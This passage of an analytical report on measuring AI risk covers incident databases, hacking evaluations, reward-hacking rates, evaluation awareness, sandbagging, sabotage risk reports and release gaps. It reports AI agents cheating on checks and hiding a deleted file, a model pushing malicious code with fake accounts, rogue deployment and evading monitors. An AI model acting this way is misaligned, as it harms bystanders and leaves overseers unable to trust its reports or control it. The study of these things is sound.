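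They then read the reports themselves, as they think a panel of experts should. They set aside Tesla's cars, which human drivers supervised, and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the start of Cruise's incidents in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. This worked much better than the formula. But they already knew the industry's history, so the exercise doesn't show that a panel could spot such a change as it happens. They also acknowledge that these turning points mark changes in the number of cars on the road rather than in how safe each car was.

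### Deepfakes, where it does not

No equivalent of the DMV tracks how much people use deepfake tools. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. As a stand-in for exposure, they used the number of people who had starred (bookmarked) eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, giving less weight to older stars. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake", because public interest might lead journalists to report more cases.

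After these adjustments, risk rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months, while the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The shift persisted under many changes to the model's settings, so it is unlikely to come from one arbitrary choice, but it still depends on the two stand-ins, stars and searches. Stars don't measure how many fakes people make, and they leave out anyone who uses a commercial app. A shocking deepfake makes people search for the word, so adjusting for searches can remove some of the real harm from the estimate.

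The 2025 results depend heavily on the use of stars as a stand-in for exposure. From February to September there were 13.2 incidents a month, the highest rate in the whole period. But the number of stars had grown so much that a more detailed version of the analysis put risk back near its long-run average. Either each tool was doing less harm, or stars had become a less accurate measure of how much the tools were used. The phase label also depended partly on judgment. The six-phase formula gave "endemic, mitigated", but Abraham and colleagues changed this to "unmitigated" because they knew of no measure that had brought lasting improvement.

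The comparison with cars is more useful for choosing a response than for measuring risk. Uber suspended testing within days after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. A regulator who wants fewer deepfakes can't rely on a company to halt them in the same way, because anonymous users around the world already have copies of the software.

### When better detection looks like more danger

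People have systematically counted software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, for much longer than they have counted AI incidents. By mid-November 2026, they had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge, because AI can search code for flaws that people had missed. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026). Many of those flaws had probably been there for years, so the surge doesn't mean that software got worse, and fixing the flaws makes it safer even though it raises the count.

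The share of recorded flaws exploited by attackers stayed near 1.4%. At that share, attackers exploit about 1,400 of 100,000 recorded flaws, compared with fewer than 700 flaws in 2025. If AI had added only flaws that attackers ignored, the share would have fallen by half.

So the number of exploited flaws seems to have roughly doubled as well. Attackers may be using AI too, or learning from the published flaws before everyone has installed the fixes. Security firms may also have become better at noticing attacks. Or attackers may be attacking about as often as before but spreading their attacks over more flaws. The number of victims and the cost of the damage would help distinguish these explanations, but a list of flaws contains neither.

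AI incident counts can rise for similar reasons. In November 2024, the OECD's incident monitor replaced its older machine-learning method for searching the news with language models, and it is reclassifying earlier cases to make them comparable.

### What the press leaves out

About half of reported incidents involve systems that generate images, video or voices, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. Fakes of famous people are newsworthy and anyone can see them, but a person wrongly rejected by hiring software may never learn that software was involved, and so never report it. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns an allegation that a company's tools secretly scored job applicants. Incident counts also depend on local coverage. The Kosovo cases had received little or no attention abroad, and nobody has made a similar search in most other countries.

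The databases also influence the press coverage they draw on. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, the Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the claim to a "study". Coverage like this encourages victims to come forward and journalists to look for more cases, which become new entries.

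Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard report form that would fix some of these problems. People filing a report would enter when the incident started, when someone detected it and when it ended, and mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. Analysts could then measure delays directly from these dates and the automatically recorded submission date. Follow-up reports would carry the number of the first report, which would prevent many duplicates. People would also enter how many people the incident affected, so analysts could distinguish a network of 15,500 scam sites from one fake picture of a puppy.

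They also want companies to monitor their systems continuously and to combine automatic alerts with reports from people. They cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Other dangerous industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this. Near misses are more common than disasters, so tracking them could reveal a problem earlier, but it would also mean more work for companies and regulators. Some laws already require companies to report the most serious incidents. Any broader requirement would probably make AI look more dangerous in the first year, because it would add cases that previously went unreported.

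The proposed form has no field for how much people use the system, so even with a completed form, a regulator couldn't tell whether ten incidents came from a thousand uses or a billion. California avoids this problem by collecting mileage separately from collisions. A similar rule for chatbots or agents could require companies to report total use at regular intervals, broken down by the same categories as the incidents.

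## Estimating risks that have not yet caused harm

An AI-assisted epidemic would enter an incident database only after it had begun, so preventing one requires estimating the risk while there are still no recorded cases. Having no recorded cases is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it looks.

### What a clean record can rule out

Let p be the chance that one trial ends in disaster. The chance that n independent trials all go well is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

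(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system causes no harm in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its risk of harm per trial, p, is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 deployments without harm, the risk could still be as high as about 0.3% per deployment. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without harm.

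The true rate may be far below the limit, but the record alone can't show that. If the rate were exactly 3/n, the chance of at least one disaster in the next n trials would be 95%. A year without a disaster therefore doesn't guarantee another, even if people use AI no more than before.

The rule also works only if someone would notice a disaster. People would notice an epidemic, but an AI might hide a flaw in a company's code. If people found only one such flaw in ten, the limit after 1,000 trials in which no flaw was found would be 3%.

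The risk from a new model is harder to estimate because the trials were of a different system. The old model may have a clean record only because it was incapable of the harm. If the new model is capable of it, a thousand safe deployments of the old one are little evidence that the new one is safe.

### Splitting the risk into parts

Safety standards for products define risk by the probability and severity of harm, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow them. They note that companies and researchers have so far made limited use of established risk methods for frontier AI. One such method is to split a disaster that nobody has observed into steps that people can test separately:

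chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that the model can do it × chance that safeguards fail

Testers can estimate the risk of a harm that has not yet happened by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it, starting with an attempt by a person who misuses the model or by the model itself. Multiplying the result by the severity of the harm gives the expected harm. If there were three steps with chances of 10%, 50% and 2%, the chance of harm would be 0.1%, or one in a thousand. Testers would need thousands of real deployments to measure that directly, but they can measure a 50% success rate at one step with a few dozen simulated attacks.

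Multiplying the estimates also multiplies their errors. If each of the three estimates is three times too low, the result is 27 times too low. The parts also affect each other. A model that is better at hacking may be better at evading the software that monitors it, and a cheaper attack will tempt more people. Each chance therefore has to be estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened.

METR used a similar split to study AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a minimal rogue deployment.

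### Whether a model could do the harm

Hacking is the dangerous ability with the clearest recent measurement. The AI Security Institute, the UK government body that evaluates frontier models, describes one test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network. The institute deliberately left a weak route for models to find in its earlier simulations, but not in this one. A security company helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

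GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The five hours in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

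The rule of three works in reverse here. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still win 12 times out of 12 in one case in 20, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is probably at least 78%. Its success rate on other networks is much less certain, because all 12 attempts were against the same one. Conditions in the test also differed from those in a real attack:

| Condition | Probable effect on the attacker |
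|---|---|
| No security staff watched the network or responded | Easier |
| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended | Easier |
| The systems lacked recent updates and one built-in protection | Easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Fewer ways in, but less to search |
| The models had no internet access | Harder |
| No human expert guided the models | Harder |

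These differences can't be combined into a probability of breaking into a real company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the test did not examine whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. The institute nevertheless calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human partner could improve it.

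The institute also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. This was the right choice for measuring ability, because refusals would have hidden it, but it makes the result a poor guide to what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. The result supports OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for hacking. A model qualifies for that rating if, for example, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal.

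The change since spring is easier to interpret than the current level. In April, the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish an older, weakly defended test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used. It can already no longer measure progress in whether the best models can break in, though it can still measure reductions in the time and cost they need.

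### Whether anyone would attempt it

No test can measure how many people want to attack a company or spread a disease. Analysts have to estimate this from past crimes, which date from when such attacks required more skill and money. Those estimates may be too low now that a successful break-in costs $168.

Testers can at least observe what models do without being asked. One common measure is reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to pass a check instead of doing the task properly. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes cheating rates for 20 models. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats every variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team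 was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The low rates are less certain, because repeating a scenario shows only how consistently a model behaves in that scenario, not how it would behave in others. A model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still be prone to cheating in about 11% of all such scenarios.

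Vaid (2026) found in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that agents also cheat more after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, those that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing this. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. A cheating rate measured on single agents may therefore be much too low for the large teams of agents that companies now use.

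The measured rate of cheating also depends on how thoroughly evaluators look for it. An earlier audit of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on tasks from the same benchmark and found it in 37.1%. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The AI Security Institute uses an AI monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower limits, because the monitor misses some cases.

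Cheating on a task is very different from deliberately causing a disaster. An agent that deletes a colleague's file is usually trying to finish its job, while the worst scenarios involve an AI that works against its developer. The two may be connected, since InternetUA describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. But nobody knows how to convert a 4.1% cheating rate into a chance of sabotage. Estimates of that chance are mostly guesses, such as Redwood Research's 0.5% for scheming.

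### When the model suspects a test

A model may recognize that it is, or may be, in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This is a further problem for behavior tests, though mostly not for capability tests. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

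A model might misbehave 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects 30% of tests, testers will measure a rate of 7.3%. If a later version suspects 96% of them, the measured rate will drop to 1.4%. That would look like a success for safety training, even though the model is just as likely to misbehave when it doesn't suspect a test.

Excluding tests that a model may have recognized as tests leaves a smaller sample. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 tests but shows signs of recognizing 960 of them as tests. If we trust only the other 40, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 7.5% on its rate of misbehavior, instead of 0.3%.

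That calculation is too pessimistic if a model that suspects it is being tested behaves as it otherwise would. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to the effect on behavior, which cheema (2026) discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity for signs that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether awareness made these choices better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the test results.

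XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models recognized the tests. The answer would greatly affect a forecast for real use.

The cyber result still holds even if the model suspected it was being tested, because that suspicion wouldn't help it break into a network. A model could, however, fail on purpose to hide what it can do, which testers call sandbagging, so test awareness casts more doubt on a failure than on a success.

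Bad behavior in a test also remains informative, despite the reasonable objection that a model might attack people in a simulation because it thinks they aren't real, as a player does in a video game. An accident at the AI Security Institute in July 2026 weakens this objection. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a hacking test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, into accepting it. No harm resulted.

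*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. This seems right, because a model that mistakes reality for a test is dangerous even if it would behave well when it knew the situation was real.

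One way to address evaluation awareness is to make tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) explains that inconsistent data or implausible responses from tools can reveal that a scenario is a test. More convincing simulations will help until models get better at detecting them. Testers could use real systems instead, but the July accident happened during a test in which a model could reach real people.

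The other response is to gather evidence outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and has auditing agents look for misbehavior. A model doing real work has less reason to suspect a test, and its mistakes are the ones that matter. But a dangerous opportunity may come up only once in millions of ordinary tasks, so the rule of three again limits what we can conclude from seeing no misbehavior. Companies still need tests because tests can create such opportunities on demand.

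### Whether safeguards would stop it, and how bad it would be

Gray Swan also measures how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeed, and 2.9% of attempts for biological weapons do. For Gemini 4 Neon, the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%. Low rates can still be a problem because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 attempts with a 1.4% success rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

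Attempts to break an AI model's safeguards aren't independent, because success depends partly on skill. Gray Swan, which runs public competitions in breaking safeguards, reports that 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts on 26 models succeeded. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at least once, and they averaged more than 130 successes each. Some of the others probably gave up early, but the average rate still likely overstates the danger from a casual user and understates the danger from an expert. A successful attempt also yields only some forbidden help, which may fall far short of a working weapon.

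When the threat comes from the model itself, the main safeguard is monitoring. According to URIBurner's summary, monitors caught over 80% of bad actions in METR's artificial scenarios. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 real cases that involved both overreach and deception, and no agent in those cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all if companies had applied it. The real cases look more reassuring than the artificial ones, but the list would not include an agent that successfully hid what it had done.

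Measurements of severity are the weakest. METR judged that the agents' observed abilities fell well short of keeping a rogue deployment running against a determined effort to shut it down, which limits how bad that outcome could have been in early 2026. The Zero Energy test ended once a model had gained control of the target systems, so it provides no estimate of the damage that would follow. Yet severity can affect the overall risk estimate more than probability does. A 0.01% chance of an accident that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths, compared with one death for a 1% chance of an accident that kills 100.

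### From the parts to a rating

AI companies combine such evidence in risk reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early one. Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic listed nine ways this could happen, such as the model planting hidden weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself out of the company's computers. For each, it named the factors that made harm unlikely and estimated their strength.

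Three general claims supported the whole argument:

- Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The three claims correspond roughly to ability, safeguards and attempts. They back each other up, because even a model with bad goals would probably fail or get caught. METR graded each claim on its evidence and reasoning. It agreed with the claim about unreliability and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main concern was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals "instinctively", without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to read. METR also wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so readers would know which findings would overturn the conclusion.

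The claim about ability soon stopped being much help. METR later put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. As models become able to do more harm, a low risk rating has to depend more on how they behave and whether safeguards work. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, affects the evidence on behavior more than the evidence on ability or safeguards.

When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report for Opus 4.6, it accepted the overall rating, that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak without further analysis and experiments. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. It also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which made it suspect there was more.

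The conclusion could be stronger than the claims supporting it because those claims are partly alternatives. If any one of the barriers holds, there is no catastrophe. This reasoning works only if the barriers don't fail together, but a model that could fool its testers might also fool its monitors. The rating is also too vague to score, since "very low" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million.

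Like Anthropic in its argument about automated research, METR would have been less sure without the model's public record. Weeks of heavy use without a major incident are good evidence against any disaster that an ordinary conversation could set off, but much weaker evidence against misbehavior that requires unusual access. Anthropic also did not have this record when it decided to release the model.

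## Publication delays and unreleased models

By the time the public can try a new model, its developer's staff have usually been using it for weeks or months. Testing the model and publishing the results take more time. An outsider's nowcast therefore describes AI as it was at an earlier date, and the faster AI improves, the more out of date the nowcast is.

### From staff access to official reports

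Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because most of the steps have dates.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | Most Anthropic employees could use an early version |
| April 7 | Anthropic announced the model |
| April | The AI Security Institute reported how it did in hacking tests |
| May | METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours |
| November 5 | METR published a chart that included the early version's score and the date staff got it |

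The chart is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The announcement came about six weeks after staff got access, and METR's time horizon came more than two months after staff got access. The table leaves out the date training ended, which companies rarely disclose. OpenAI did disclose that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release.

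Outsiders could test Mythos Preview in the spring only because Anthropic gave them access. According to Scientific American, the company declined to release the model publicly because it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. People without access had to guess, as Redwood Research did at the start of April. By then, Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version for more than a month.

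Official reports take longer. Anthropic's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its review of the section on automated research on May 8, a month after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic's next report, in August, covered the models it had on July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it from METR 16 weeks after July 15.

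Annual reports are even slower. Stanford's AI Index usually comes out in April and mostly covers the previous calendar year. Its newest results are over three months old when it appears and about 15 months old when the next edition replaces it.

### What a delay costs

If time horizons double at a steady rate, the growth that a delay hides is:

growth hidden = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
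|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (staff access to announcement, Mythos Preview) | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 16 weeks (July models to METR's review) | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 15 months (an annual report just before the next one) | 4.4 times | 18 times |

Suppose the best models could do 10-hour tasks when a report's data were collected three months ago. They could now do tasks of about 13.5 hours at the slower pace, or about 18 hours at the faster pace. At the faster pace, outsiders would need results in under seven weeks to be as well informed as they used to be with a three-month delay at the slower pace. But tests of stronger models tend to take longer to prepare. The AI Security Institute needed five months to build Zero Energy, during which time horizons would have grown about 2.6-fold at the faster pace.

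The formula assumes smooth growth, but models arrive one at a time. A three-month delay hides no progress if no better model appeared in those months, while a much shorter delay can hide a large jump. On Anthropic's version of the capability index, Mythos Preview scored roughly eight points above Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. A gain of that size took about six months at the previous pace.

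### A release gap of about five points

The release gap is the part of the delay that outsiders can do least about. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe*, Brinton estimated the gap from METR's chart, which shows scores on Anthropic's index for released and internal models and dates each internal model by when most employees could use it. Brinton averaged the daily difference between the internal and public scores from late February to late September 2026. If the best internal model led by eight points for 60 days and then, after a release, by two points for another 60, the average would be five.

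Brinton's actual average was also about five points. It rises to 5.4 after allowing for a period when Anthropic had rolled back Fable, the version of Mythos it offers to the general public with extra safeguards. Another way of calculating the average gives 4.5.

Converting points to months requires knowing how fast the index rises. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post about the same chart, uses a trend of 29 points a year:

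5 ÷ 29 × 12 = 2.1 months

Brinton's other averages give a lead of 1.9 to 2.2 months for the internal models. dprkay's other trend lines, which rise about 27 to 35 points a year, give 1.7 to 2.2 months for a five-point gap. So about two months is a reasonable estimate if the scores are right, though dprkay warns that their margins of error are very big. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-month lead would make the internal models' time horizon about 1.5 times as long as the public models'.

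dprkay found a much smaller gap by comparing models from the same day. Two internal models on the chart share their dates with public ones and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress. The two estimates are compatible. The gap should be small on the day of a release and widen when staff get the next model, so an average over seven months should be larger than the gap on release days.

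Brinton's average could be wrong in either direction. The calculation starts when Mythos Preview reached most of the staff, just as the gap jumped. Starting a few weeks earlier would probably have lowered the average. But the average could also be too low, because some researchers may have had each model before most employees did, and the chart may not include every internal model. The estimate covers only Anthropic.

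The index may also fail to measure the abilities that matter most inside the company. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased "Model 2", apparently one of the two models that dprkay found to be only slightly ahead of public ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic left out many general skills because the model was for internal work. If so, a model can lead by under two points on a general index and by much more in AI research.

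### Why the gap may grow, and why it may not

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the gap to grow, partly because faster progress widens it even if release delays stay the same. Before progress sped up, Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year, so a two-month head start amounted to 2.5 points. The same head start now amounts to nearly five points, and it would amount to almost ten if the pace doubled again.

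Patel thinks the head start will lengthen as well, because a public release takes work that internal use doesn't. The company has to build filters against misuse, design an interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud providers and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model in skills that its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. This work takes people away from building the next model. Patel adds that releases could become unpopular once each one threatens more jobs, and companies might prefer to avoid the political reaction.

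Misuse is already a reason for holding models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that people at both companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. Some want the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But OpenAI itself told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even when that cost it money.

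Anthropic and OpenAI also have commercial reasons to release models quickly. They earn money by selling access to their models, and they need a lot of it to pay for computing power. Customers can also switch when a rival offers something better. Holding back a model with a dangerous ability does less to prevent misuse once a rival sells one with the same ability. Long delays before release aren't new, as GPT-4's seven-month delay shows, so it isn't clear that the delays have been growing.

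These pressures are weakest for a company that is well ahead, which is the case that worries Patel. Such a company loses few customers by waiting, and it may expect to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling today's models. It could also sell what a model produces without releasing the model. Mills describes such a proposal, in which companies would keep their best models internal and offer products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Revenue could then keep growing while the release gap widened. As long as several companies are close together, the delay before release will probably not change much, but the capability gap between released and unreleased models will still grow if progress keeps speeding up.

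### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal limit on how soon a company may use a new model for AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, a slower pace at the frontier, and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement means that AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. As Patel describes the speed limit, a company that had just trained a model could not use it to help develop a more capable one for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and much longer later.

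If a company finished a new model every two months, a 90-day wait would keep its researchers one or two models behind the newest. At the current trend, Anthropic's index rises about seven points in 90 days, somewhat more than Brinton's average release gap.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, so 14 days leaves little or no time to act on the result. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave enough time, provided testers got the model at the start.

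A company could wait in private, so the public would learn nothing from Amodei's waiting period alone. Patel therefore proposes that no company be allowed to use a model to build its successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. A week earlier, Brinton had suggested a simpler rule that would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. Brinton doubts that this rule would slow progress enough on its own, but thinks it would cost the companies little revenue and let the United States keep its lead over China.

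Either rule would make nowcasting easier. Companies might still have stronger models than the public had seen, but they could not use them for AI research. Under Patel's version, outsiders would also have three months to test a model before the company used it to develop the next one. Patel expects other benefits, including more warning for governments and less risk that one company secretly gains overwhelming power. *Beware delaying public deployment* similarly recommends against delaying a public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use of AI.

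Enforcement would depend on what counts as a new model. METR's chart has separate points for early and later versions of the same model, and a company could keep improving one model in small steps without calling it new. A rule based on measured capability would cover those improvements, but it would need an index precise enough to detect a gain of a few points.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction that doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an agreement with China, since the American lead is much shorter than the time needed.

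### Models that seem too dangerous to release

An obvious objection to Patel's amendment is that some models may be too dangerous to release to the public. A determined user can keep rewording a request until the model helps with a biological weapon, and monitors may not notice. Forcing a company to release such a model before using it for research could cause the disaster the rule is meant to prevent.

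Patel replies that a company with such weak safeguards should not let the model build its successor either. Monitors that can't catch a user making a weapon can't be trusted to catch agents that corrupt the next model's training data or leave weaknesses in secure test environments so that later models can escape. Under the amendment, a company could also take as long as it needed to build safeguards before releasing the model, but the model could not do AI research in the meantime.

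Some evidence supports this suspicion of internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticized safety policies for concentrating on tests before public release, which suits products such as cars that mainly endanger the customer. In Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026), AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that companies had often not put safeguards on internal use. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

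Patel replies that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. This argument is strongest when the company distrusts the model and weaker when it distrusts the users. A perfectly obedient model would be dangerous in the hands of a terrorist but might be safe with a few hundred vetted researchers. Resisting malicious users matters much more when anyone can sign up, and it is doubtful that a company must solve that problem before letting a model build its successor. The company could have good control over its own agents and still be unable to stop every clever criminal.

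Patel would allow the public version to refuse to help with advanced AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use it to speed up theirs. This would protect the American lead but make the amendment less useful for measurement, because outsiders could not test the ability that matters most for the pace of progress. Companies could give selected testers a version without the refusals, just as the AI Security Institute measured GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability with the safeguards off.

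## What companies know that outsiders do not

Outsiders who test an unreleased model can learn what it can do, but not how quickly its developer is producing better ones or how much of that speed comes from AI. That requires examining the company's training records, its staffing and the test scores of models that only employees have used. METR did this at Anthropic and published its assessment on November 5, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Readers can't check most of the evidence that persuaded METR, because Anthropic redacted it.

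### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied benchmark scores, the computing power used in training, headcount and how employees used AI. Anthropic also shared measurements from the main stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR calling this access unprecedented.

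METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR relied instead on Anthropic's records of those models' scores. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion by then, so outsiders must still rely on Anthropic's own account of the split.

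### How two slopes gave a factor of 1.9

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend up to October 2025 and another after it, and compared the slopes:

acceleration = index points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ index points gained per year before

The two trends rise by roughly 29 and 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. At the faster rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously would have made in two.

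| Analysis | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
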